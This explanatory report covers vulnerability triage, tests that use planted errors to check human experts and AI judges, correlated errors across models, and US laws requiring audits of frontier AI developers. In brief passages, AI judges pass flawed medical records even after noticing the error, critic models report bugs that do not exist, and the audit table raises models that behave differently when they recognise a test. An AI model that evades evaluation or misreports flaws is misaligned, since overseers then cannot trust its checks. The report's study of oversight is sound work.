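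On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported an attack that worked, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. The security firm Wiz followed on 24 August. Fixing the flaw became the top priority for the Foundation's security staff and took them ten weeks, even though they eventually worked through weekends and around the clock.

Daubois says that ruling out an AI-written report of a crash that doesn't reproduce takes as long as confirming a real bug. If every report took equally long, the team would have spent about seven times as long checking the 106 reports it closed as checking the 15 published vulnerabilities. This is a rough estimate, because some of the closed reports were duplicates that may have been quick to recognise.

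Details of the vulnerability began circulating on 20 October, before PHP had released a fix, and Calif mistakenly published a video of the attack. Chainguard, a software supplier that had received the patch in advance, released it early, which gave attackers a chance to study it while most users were still waiting. PHP released the fix a day early, on 21 October. Owners took hundreds of websites offline. The patches didn't cover versions older than PHP 8.2, and Greig cites an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer receive updates.

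*PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the world largely avoided a wave of mass hacks. In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the security industry had overreacted. The lack of mass attacks can't settle this, because many people installed the patch or took their sites offline in time, so the warning may have prevented the attacks that would have shown it was correct.

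Someone who judges vulnerability reports therefore gets quick feedback on whether a flaw is real, but much poorer feedback on how severe it is. Quick feedback is one of the conditions that Kahneman and Klein set for reliable expertise. Quarkslab's auditors saw PHP crash each time they tested it, but nobody showed that their severity rating was too low until two years later.

PHP's team soon had to make another such judgement. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* that a third flaw required "a very unlikely combination" of settings, so the team left the fix for a routine release. This was reasonable for an exhausted team. But the 2024 delay also came partly from a belief that nobody knew how to attack the flaw, so a decision like this needs a date for reconsidering it.

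### Incomplete fixes and empty reports

Stenberg says that fixing a confirmed flaw in curl is usually quick, but PHP's experience shows that a flaw's location can matter a great deal. PHP's two critical flaws were in code that nearly every request to a PHP site uses, so a small change there can affect a lot of other software.

A fix can also stop the reported attack but fail against a slightly different one. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one of the seven critical flaws PHP patched on 19 November was an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. Rerunning the original test shows only that the original attack no longer works. The auditor has to understand the cause well enough to think of other ways to trigger the flaw, then check that ordinary uses of the program still work.

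A report that lists no flaws is even harder to judge. On 24 August 2026 Stenberg wrote that Mythos couldn't find any more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Aisle then ran its own system, and a day later Stenberg posted that Aisle had sent 29 reports. Fort (2026) recounts in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that six of them became published vulnerabilities. Fort was promoting Aisle's product, but Stenberg's posts support the basic sequence of events.

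According to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), the curl release of 14 October fixed 22 more vulnerabilities. Anthropic's own scanning service sent its 45 findings three weeks later. Developers may have introduced some of these flaws after August, and the service may report smaller problems than the earlier scan did. Even so, "found nothing" clearly reflected the limits of a particular search more than the state of the code.

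An auditor can estimate how many flaws two searches missed from the number that both found, a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one search finds 20 real flaws, another finds 15, and 5 appear in both. The second search found 5 of the first search's 20 flaws, or a quarter. If it also found a quarter of all the flaws, there are about 60 in total. The two searches found 30 different flaws between them, so about 30 remain.

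This estimate assumes that the searches are independent and that all flaws are equally easy to find. AI systems built in similar ways will probably find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, which would make the estimate too low. If both searches had found the same 20 flaws, the formula would give a total of 20, even if both systems had missed many others.

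## Tests with planted errors, for experts and for AI checkers

Someone who plants errors knows the true total, whereas two searches of the same code give only an estimate of how many flaws remain. Researchers have recently used planted errors to test both experts and AI checkers, which are AI systems used to find errors in another system's outputs.

### Claims hidden in AI research reports

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested how well specialists check "deep research" reports, which are long literature reviews by AI agents that search for papers and combine what they find. A report can contain hundreds of claims, and checking a hard claim can take hours.

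The specialists were PhD students in fields such as public health, control theory and environmental engineering. Each had published at least one peer-reviewed first-author paper in the area they would be checking. Each wrote six research questions, received an AI report on each one, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about. The test covered 15 reports, so there were probably only five specialists.

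They judged 621 claims, including 143 hidden claims that the research team already knew to be false (120) or true (23).

The team made each false claim by altering a sentence from a report, imitating errors that AI models had made in a pilot study. Some alterations misattributed findings. In a report on antibiotic resistance in soil, the team swapped the names of two papers, so each got credit for the other's finding. Other alterations distorted the evidence, such as one that changed one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. A third kind overstated a conclusion. A study of 245 Duolingo learners had found that persistence was among the factors associated with better listening scores, and the team changed the sentence to say it was the primary factor.

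The team chose narrow statements with a citation, such as a single statistic, for the true claims. An AI model and then a person confirmed that the cited source supported each one. When the team later revealed the hidden claims, the specialists agreed with 99.3% of the intended answers.

Working alone, the specialists got 87 of the 143 hidden claims right, or 60.8%. They had good reason to try, because they knew that the material contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing.

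Someone who called every claim unsupported would have scored 84%, but would also have wrongly rejected the 73% of unaltered claims that were supported. Because most claims in the set were unsupported, accuracy mainly measures the catch rate, the share of unsupported claims that the specialists identified. Huang and colleagues don't report the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately, but the totals put the catch rate between 53%, if the specialists got all 23 supported claims right, and 73%, if they got none right.

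### Letting an AI challenge the verdicts

In three further rounds, an AI checker also gave verdicts on the claims, with reasons. When it disagreed with a specialist, the specialist compared the two sets of reasons and decided whether to change their verdict. The team used a stronger checker in each round. The team told the specialists that both they and the checker could be wrong, but not how good the checker was.

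| Round | AI checker | Claims needing a specialist's work | Share of specialists' time | Hidden claims right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| Round 1 | General research agent using GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| Round 2 | Purpose-built checker using GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| Round 3 | Purpose-built checker using GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are much more reliable when they settle disputes than when they judge claims from scratch. The percentages they report for round 1 are enough to reconstruct what happened to the hidden claims:

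| Specialist's first verdict | AI checker's verdict | Claims | Specialist's new verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

Working alone, the AI checker was right on 104 claims. The specialists were right on 87 by themselves and on 115 after considering the AI's objections. When only the AI was right, they switched to its answer 80% of the time. When only they were right, they kept their answer 83% of the time. The physicians in the dermatology trial did each about 64% of the time. The specialists may have done better because they could weigh the AI's written reasons against their own, although the tasks were too different for a fair comparison.

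When the specialist and the AI were both wrong, the specialist never ended up with the right answer. This is partly because the procedure reopened a claim only if the AI disagreed with the specialist, so a claim on which both made the same mistake was not reopened.

No group of specialists reconsidered the claims without AI verdicts, so the study can't show how much of the rise from 60.8% to 90.9% came from the AI. The specialists returned to the same reports several times, and a second look alone might have helped. They may also have become more inclined to call any claim false, as well as better at telling true claims from false ones. The final score of 130 out of 143 means they caught at least 89% of the false claims, but with only 23 true claims, they could have wrongly flagged anywhere from none to 57% of those.

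An organisation that copied this method could save specialists' time by having them settle only some of the disputes. Huang and colleagues replayed their data as if the specialists had reviewed a random half of the disputes in each round, and accuracy still reached 85.3% after three rounds. With three quarters reviewed, it reached 89.5%.

Adding a second specialist seems less promising. In the pilot study, people became slower and less accurate when they worked even slightly outside their own specialty. Second reviewers also often deferred to the first.

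### Errors that experts notice and errors they don't look for

The study of teaching videos, which found a catch rate of 44%, also shows how the size of an error matters. Dong and colleagues planted the errors in an AI's scores for the videos. Twelve graduates with teaching experience first rated 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons. The analysis covered 26 scores that the researchers had changed by at least two points.

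The raters caught 29% of the errors when the researchers had changed the score by two points, 41% when the change was three points, and 55% when it was four points, which turned the lowest possible score into the highest or the reverse.

The raters rarely changed their own scores after seeing the AI's. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. A rater who scored the video correctly at first should keep that score when the AI's is wrong, so an organisation can't tell whether auditors have noticed an error by looking for changes in their answers. It has to ask them whether they think the AI is wrong.

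Dong and colleagues also left out an important kind of planted error, the kind a rater could detect only with knowledge from outside the video. Yet one video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, put the copying of DNA at the wrong stage. The AI caught the mistake, but all 12 raters accepted the explanation, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

Experts can also miss errors they would easily recognise, because they never look for them. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten researchers recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center examined an AI's answers about papers they had written. All ten noticed that the AI had misinterpreted something in their work. Only one checked the citations without being asked. Another found a citation error by chance, because the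 AI had got that researcher's own name wrong.

The ten then worked through a list of 34 questions based on known types of error, and eight of them found mistakes in citations. No group took a second look without the list, so some of the improvement may have come from looking again. But the list included questions about citations, which most of the researchers hadn't thought to check. Working through it also tired them out. A shorter list, limited to the checks that experts tend to forget, would probably be more useful.

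These were natural errors made by Mixtral 8x7B, an old and fairly small model. Martin-Boyle and colleagues counted how many researchers found each type of error but not how many errors the answers contained, so their study gives no catch rate.

### How AI judges and fixed rules compare

An AI checker can keep checking citations without fatigue. OpenAI tested AI checking on computer code in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model trained to point out errors in another model's work. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that such models caught more bugs than people paid to review the code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the AI's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

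However, the models also reported bugs that didn't exist. Human reviewers working with the models caught about as many real bugs as the models did alone, but made fewer false reports.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, November 2026) compared AI judges with a simpler program that applies fixed rules. Ghafouri began with 193 correct records of tasks in a simulated hospital system, such as looking up a laboratory result and then ordering a drug. AI agents had produced most of these records, and scripts the rest. Ghafouri then made 416 faulty copies, each with one planted error. Six AI models judged every record, and the program checked details such as the patient's identity, the dose, and whether the agent had looked up the necessary result before placing an order.

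| Planted error | Caught by the rules | Caught by a majority of AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Action that contradicts the laboratory result | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 100% | 95% |
| Value from the patient's record misreported | 70% | 35% |
| Order reported as placed but never sent | 100% | 90% |
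| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 71% | 87% |

Together, the rules and the majority of judges caught 97% of the errors. This is at least as good as the roughly 96% they would have caught if they had missed errors independently, since both would then have missed 13% × 29% = 3.8%. For every type of error except misreported values, either the rules or the judges caught every case, so the errors that both missed must all have been misreported values. Both missed about a fifth of those.

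The 97% is only the share of errors caught. The test couldn't measure how often the rules raised false alarms, because it counted a record as correct only if the record had passed them. The individual judges flagged between 1% and 14% of the correct records. If one record in 100 were faulty, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would point to a real error.

The judges also needed the evidence. With only the agent's final answer, they couldn't tell faulty records from correct ones and flagged about 56% of the correct ones. With the agent's actions and the hospital data as well, they flagged only 7% of the correct ones and caught most of the errors. Adding the agent's own reasoning reduced their detection of misreported values by 18 percentage points.

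### Why another test of AI judges went so badly

Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026), in *CLExEval*, found that AI judges passed many answers that clinicians had failed. The clinicians had scored AI diagnoses of rare diseases, and the researchers gave 142 failures that had scored very low to four AI judges, along with the correct diagnoses. GPT-4o-mini, the strictest judge, passed 48% of them. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model, passed all 138 for which it produced a valid score. The answers came from these same two models, so each was grading some of its own answers.

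All four judges were small or old, but size alone doesn't explain the result. One of the smallest judges in Ghafouri's study, with 8 billion parameters, caught 87% of the planted errors by itself, while another model of that size marked 89% of the failures in the rare-disease study as passes.

The judges also had the correct diagnosis in front of them, so they didn't lack information. A more likely explanation is that they had to grade a whole line of reasoning, much of which sounded good. In one case, an AI mentioned in its reasoning signs of a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but its final answer put the blockage in the duodenum, the first part of the intestine, and the judges gave it full marks. Most of Ghafouri's planted errors were simpler to check, because this only required comparing an order with the patient's record.

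The two studies' results are also more similar than their headline figures suggest. On misreported values, a majority of Ghafouri's judges caught only 35% of the errors, worse than GPT-4o-mini's 52% on the rare diseases. In a sample of 40 records that judges had called safe, the judges acknowledged in nine of their explanations that a value contradicted the patient's record. Apparently they sometimes noticed an error but still didn't flag the record.

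Ajmal M. and colleagues tested the judges only on failures, so a judge that rejected everything would have looked perfect. Running the same judges on both sets of errors, with correct answers mixed in, would show how much of the difference comes from the task. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably catch more errors.

Medical training didn't make the AI judges safer in either study. MedGemma, the medical version of Google's Gemma 3, failed to flag four of nine tenfold overdoses in Ghafouri's test, while the general version flagged all nine. Hospitals choosing an AI checker should test it on planted errors before assuming that a medical model is better.

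### When a second checker makes the same mistakes

Ghafouri's six judges did only slightly better as a group than the best judge did alone. The best judge's catch rate was 81 percentage points above its false-alarm rate, and the group's was about 85 points above. The rules helped more because they missed different errors.

*ClinEdge* (2026) found similar overlap on unusual cases from real patients. Seven AI systems all failed the same 11 of the 32 cases. On one hip X-ray, all seven missed a second fracture. In nine of 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. The systems would presumably share fewer mistakes on routine cases, but doctors most need a second opinion on unusual ones.

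Better models may not solve this problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which more capable models made more correlated errors. In its own tests, both models tested accepted 13.3% of the false claims. Reading the models' internal activity instead of their written answers reduced this to 9.1%. The improvement came from greater accuracy, since the remaining errors were at least as correlated as before.

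A clinician and an AI may make a better pair than two AIs. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite a study of 2,133 written cases in which the errors of physicians and models overlapped less than those of different models. They propose that each hospital measure this overlap on its own cases by recording whether the clinician, working alone, was right and whether the AI was right.

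Amoei and colleagues give an invented example in which clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the AI in 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases. In the example, both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject an AI if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance.

That threshold seems too strict. The AI in the example is right in 84% of the cases where the clinician is wrong, compared with 92.5% if their errors were independent. It could still be a valuable second check. By the paper's calculation, a clinician and an AI with truly independent errors would pass this test in only 3% of 1,000-case audits. A hospital would do better to measure how many of its clinicians' errors the AI catches and how many false alarms it raises.

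Answering after the clinician can also make the AI's opinion less independent. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial, in which an AI answered either before or after the clinician. The AI gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in 3% when it answered first. A hospital that wants an independent opinion from an AI should therefore not show it the clinician's opinion beforehand.

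### Projected threats in airport security

Airports use planted errors to train people as well as to test them. Many use threat image projection, software that adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports the threat, the system immediately reveals that it was artificial.

Threat image projection could improve detection by making threats less rare and by giving screeners feedback that they would otherwise almost never get, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At many airports, EU rules require screeners who catch too few projected threats to take remedial training and pass a test before they return to work.

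The most direct evidence of a benefit comes from a laboratory experiment. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among misshapen Ls in displays of 12 characters. Only 10% of the displays contained a T. Each student completed one block of 250 displays without feedback, and another with 50 extra displays. At least half of the extra displays contained a T, and after each one the students learned whether it did.

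The students found more of the rare Ts in the block with extra displays, not counting the extra displays. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition, so the students hadn't simply become more suspicious. Practice is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the order of the blocks was random.

When students in later experiments had to look for both a T and an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. Eye tracking showed that the extra displays drew students' attention towards shapes like the frequent target, but didn't make them inspect more characters. The final experiment suggests that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone.

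Neither Becker and colleagues nor Riz à Porta and colleagues compared working screeners who were shown projected threats with screeners who weren't. An airport could make this comparison by sending covert testers with dummy weapons through checkpoints with and without projected threats. More evidence supports practice on a computer away from the checkpoint. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies showing that screeners need such training, initially and at regular intervals, to keep detecting threats well.

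Projected threats can also look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images from their airport. After correcting for how they chose the images, the researchers found that 34% looked unrealistic in at least one way. Some showed a threat that seemed to pass through another object, and others showed one where no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The screeners there caught 88% of projected threats, but they may catch fewer real ones if some projected threats are easier to spot because they look fake.

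### What would carry over to AI outputs

If an organisation planted 50 errors in every 1,000 outputs, errors would no longer seem rare, which is apparently what helped the students. Auditors would also get some of the feedback on missed errors that their ordinary work lacks.

Planting whole outputs would add a lot of work when each one takes a long time to check. The students in the letter experiment took about three seconds to decide that there was no target, but the oncologist who checked AI treatment recommendations needed at least 45 minutes for each one. At that rate, 50 extra recommendations would take nearly a working week. Altering a single claim in a document that the auditor has to check anyway, as Huang and colleagues did, would add less work. The software would then have to restore the correct claim before anyone could act on the document, because a planted overdose must never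 reach a patient.

The variety of AI errors is a harder problem. Guns have a recognisable shape, and the students improved mainly at finding letters they had often seen in the extra displays. Practice on invented court cases might likewise help lawyers find more invented cases without helping them notice when a real case doesn't support the argument it is cited for. Trainers would need to plant many kinds of error, including omissions such as missing warnings, and update them as models change. Even then, attention to visual features may have little to do with judging whether a claim is true.

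Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones. Huang and colleagues print three examples of altered sentences, two of which lack a web link that the original included. If the specialists saw them in that form, the missing link was a clue. If auditors catch 80% of planted errors but only 40% of natural ones, a manager who relies on the planted-error score will expect them to miss 10 out of 50 natural errors, when they will miss 30.

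An organisation can check for this problem by also testing auditors on natural errors discovered later, such as the "basilar ganglia" in Google's paper. If auditors catch a much larger share of the planted errors than of the natural ones, the planted errors are too easy. This test is imperfect because natural errors that somebody has found are probably easier to catch than those still undiscovered.

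The material also needs many outputs that experts have confirmed are correct, so that auditors get feedback on false alarms as well as missed errors.

Huang and colleagues revealed the hidden claims only after the specialists had finished the main work, and Dong and colleagues used planted errors only as a test. Neither study shows whether practice with planted errors makes experts better auditors. A trial could randomly assign auditors to three groups: one gets planted errors with feedback, one gets the same errors without feedback, and one gets neither planted errors nor feedback. All three would then check a new set of outputs containing natural errors, and researchers would compare the groups' catch rates and false-alarm rates.

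## Laws that require AI audits and the shortage of people to do them

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first American law to require audits of AI developers. It requires only that auditors have "demonstrated competence". It doesn't require testing them with planted errors, which would show how good they are. Massachusetts and Congress are considering stricter rules, and there may be too few people to do the audits.

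### What the Illinois Act requires

The audit requirement applies to companies that have trained an AI model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It covers catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

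Each of these companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, protects unreleased models from theft, and uses outsiders to assess risks. An outside auditor checks once a year whether the company has complied.

Suppose a company promises in its framework that biologists will test each new model for help with biological weapons before release, and that any model above a certain score will get extra filters. An auditor could compare the test date with the release date, confirm that the biologists tested the version the company released, look up the score, and check that the filters were on if the score was high enough to require them. A good compliance auditor could do most of this without knowing any biology, but wouldn't notice if the test covered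 the wrong things.

In *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, Irwin (2026) calls the Illinois audit fairly light-touch because it measures companies against their own promises. This is mostly right, but the audit covers a whole section of the Act, which also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. If a company announces that its model gives no useful help with biological weapons, the auditor arguably has to find out whether that is true, or at least whether the company had reasonable grounds for saying it, and either task takes a biologist.

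The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but it can restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor's report must assess the company's internal controls, describe any material deviations from the requirements, explain the method, and name everyone who took part. The lead auditor signs the report, and the company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

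A company that doesn't get the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so bad publicity is probably the greater deterrent. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who does the job badly.

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so no auditor can check a full year of compliance with a framework until the end of that year.

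### Who may audit in Illinois

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or contracting with people who have "technical expertise in the safety of frontier models". Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's result.

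Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, write that the Act describes "a profession that does not exist" and provides for no licence, registry or disciplinary board. They think the big accounting firms know how to audit a company against a written framework but will struggle to combine that method with expertise in frontier AI. Specialist evaluation groups have the expertise, but they test models and don't normally certify compliance.

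The two columnists co-founded AIQA Global, a company that sells AI governance and assurance, so they stand to gain if Illinois developers need a new kind of auditor. They describe the gaps in the Act accurately but overstate one point, claiming that it forbids evaluation groups from auditing companies they have research relationships with. The Act forbids only financial interests, and an unpaid research project may not count as one. This matters because most of the groups that understand frontier models have worked with the companies that make them.

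Someone who recently left an AI company may still own shares in it. The Act requires the audit report to disclose conflicts of interest among the staff, but it doesn't clearly bar a firm from putting that person on the audit team.

### The Massachusetts and federal proposals

The Massachusetts Senate has proposed going further than Illinois. A July amendment, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would require an annual compliance audit in almost the same words as the Illinois Act, so one audit could probably satisfy both states. It would also require independent evaluations of the risks at least every 120 days.

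In each evaluation, outside evaluators would assess every type of catastrophic risk, considering what the models can do and how well the safeguards work. They would also assess how far the models can automate AI research, and review the developer's latest risk report, including whether its redactions are appropriate. They would have access to the developer's most capable models and could question the company. The evaluators would publish their own report, whereas in Illinois the company publishes the auditor's report.

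The amendment is also stricter about independence. Before accepting the work, evaluators would have to disclose their funding and any recent work for the developer, and certify in writing that they don't depend on it financially. The state attorney general would write standards for evaluators, explore licensing them, and help new evaluation groups with funding. The attorney general could also rate evaluators on criteria including their record of finding material risks.

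That rating could be misleading, because a record shows the problems an evaluator found but not the ones they missed. The attorney general could estimate how often evaluators miss problems by asking developers to hide a known weakness in a test version of a model and seeing which evaluators find it.

For companies that already qualify, the audits and evaluations would start on 1 January 2027, but the attorney general would have a year after the law took effect to produce the plan for setting standards and supporting evaluators. The first evaluators might therefore finish three rounds before anyone had defined the qualifications they need.

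The proposal may never become law. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, explains that it is part of an economic development bill. The Senate passed its version on 24 July, but the version the House passed earlier that month contains nothing on frontier AI. Negotiators from both chambers began working on a single text on 30 July and had not agreed on one by 3 December. The bill will fail if they don't finish by 5 January 2027.

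The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagrees with other large technology companies about the bill's evaluations. Two trade groups, CCIA and SIIA (2026), opposed an earlier version of the bill with an annual audit, citing "significant practical and implementation concerns". Both groups represent technology companies, which have a reason to stress how hard audits would be.

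In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would create a federal system of independent verification organisations (IVOs), which audit AI developers and belong to neither the industry nor the government. According to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, an article by a supporter of the bill, the Department of Commerce would license IVOs and set minimum technical qualifications for them.

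The FRONTIER Act has two tiers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes an annual compliance audit for large developers, similar to the one in Illinois. According to BillTrack50's summary, IVOs would also assess, on an ongoing basis, whether very large developers' frameworks reduce the risks enough. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* gives the thresholds for each tier.

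| | Illinois Act | Massachusetts Senate proposal | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Law | In negotiation between the two chambers | In committee |
| Developers covered | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| Compliance audit | Every year from 2028 | Every year from 2027 | Every year |
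| Outside judgement of the risks | None required | At least every 120 days | Ongoing, for developers with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending |
| Qualifications | Demonstrated competence | Demonstrated competence, with standards to follow | Federal licence for IVOs |

All three apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The federal bill would also override state laws that impose new duties on developers in areas including auditing, so it could void the Illinois audit requirement.

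LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Irwin thinks it is unlikely to pass in this Congress. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on another bill that would use IVOs. Jacobs told Irwin that the government would do some of the work until there were enough IVOs. That seems a sensible way to avoid requiring audits that nobody can perform. California and dozens of countries also want mandatory audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

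### What is known about the shortage

Irwin's article reports that too few people have the right skills for a system as demanding as the Massachusetts proposal. Her evidence is mostly the opinion of people in the field. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told her that "the AI universe is a very small one" and that very few people in it can answer the technical and governance questions an audit raises. Nat Purser called ongoing auditing "a really intensive ask", but didn't think the challenge would be insurmountable.

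Purser directs US policy at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, launched in January 2026. AVERI designs standards for audits and mostly leaves the auditing to others. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says it aims to "envision, enable, and incentivize frontier AI auditing".

Counts of AI auditors are scarce, and the following figures don't show how many people could do a frontier audit or how many jobs are unfilled. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that AVERI wanted $13 million to pay for 14 staff and two years of operations, and had raised $7.5 million. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has placed six people at Anthropic. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge, says he has audited around 30 AI companies.

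Better evidence would be easy to collect. Evaluation groups could publish how many vacancies they have and how long they take to fill them. Illinois could ask each developer how many qualified firms offered to do its audit. If usually only one firm offers, developers can't replace a poor auditor, and the state can't be strict about qualifications.

Many who comment on the shortage have a stake in how lawmakers respond to it. They include the founders of AIQA Global and the trade groups. AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, whose insurance business would benefit from reliable audits, and Fathom, a group that campaigns for IVOs. Fathom praised the FRONTIER Act for building "a competitive marketplace of independent verifiers". Competition could attract more people to the work, but if developers choose their own verifiers, it could also reward the most lenient verifiers.

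The shortage may still be real. Trade groups that oppose audits and non-profits that want them both expect audits to be hard to carry out. But they could all be repeating the same impression, and nobody has published a measurement of the shortage.

### How many people Massachusetts would need

The Massachusetts schedule is specific enough for a rough estimate. It depends on these assumptions:

- Six developers qualify. Nobody has published an official list, though Illinois has to start one after developers begin filing disclosure statements in 2027.
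- Each developer has three evaluations a year, the fewest that a 120-day limit normally allows.
- Each evaluation takes 16 people eight weeks.
- Each annual compliance audit takes six people ten weeks.
- A full-time auditor works 44 weeks a year and spends 33 of them on audits. The rest goes on training, recruitment and designing tests.

The evaluations then take 6 × 3 × 16 × 8 = 2,304 person-weeks each year, and the compliance audits take 6 × 6 × 10 = 360. Dividing the total of 2,664 by 33 gives about 81 full-time people.

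| Work | People on each team | Full-time staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 2 | 9 |
| Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | 2 | 9 |
| Cyberattacks and security | 3 | 13 |
| Loss of control and automated AI research | 4 | 17 |
| Running the models and building tests | 3 | 13 |
| Leading the evaluation and writing the report | 2 | 9 |
| Annual compliance audits | 6 | 11 |
| Total | | 81 |

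The team sizes and durations are guesses. If an evaluation took four weeks instead of eight, the total would fall to about 46. If twelve developers qualified, it would be about 161. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two either way, but the true number is very unlikely to be in the thousands.

This makes the shortage look different from the one Irwin's headline suggests. Mercor has already recruited so many professionals to grade AI that finding nine biologists shouldn't be hard. The 30 people in the fourth and fifth rows are probably hard to find, because they need to know how frontier models work and AI companies want to hire the same people. Specialist biologists also have tempting offers, such as OpenAI's well-paid biosafety job.

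Money seems to be a smaller obstacle for the developers. AVERI's budget is about $464,000 per person per year, including overheads. At that rate, 81 people would cost about $38 million a year, or $6.3 million per developer. That is about 1.3% of revenue for the smallest company covered and a far smaller share for the largest. Evaluators could pay well if developers or a pooled fund covered the cost.

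The laboratory trial with biology novices took eight weeks, not counting design, recruitment and analysis, so evaluators on a 120-day cycle couldn't repeat such a trial for every new model. They would have to rely mostly on tests and expert opinion, even though experts' forecasts for that trial were far too high. Several evaluation groups could share a longer trial that runs alongside the regular evaluations.

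### Who belongs on an audit team

Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Chiodo thinks every job at the developer needs a counterpart among the auditors, because otherwise nobody can audit that job. An auditor who has never prepared training data, for example, won't know what to ask the people who do.

His rule is a good start, but an audit team that mirrors the developer's staff will lack the same expertise the developer lacks. If a company has no virologist, the team won't have one either, and that may be the very problem the audit should find. A team needs people with expertise in each risk as well as people for each job at the company.

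| What the team has to find out | Who can find out |
|---|---|
| Did the company run the promised tests on the version it released? | A compliance auditor and an engineer |
| Would those tests detect useful help with a biological weapon? | A biologist with laboratory experience and someone who designs experiments |
| Could an outsider steal the model? | A security researcher |
| Did the model behave differently because it recognised the test? | A researcher who studies AI evaluations |
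| Does a redaction protect a trade secret or hide bad news? | A lawyer, with the specialist whose finding the company redacted |

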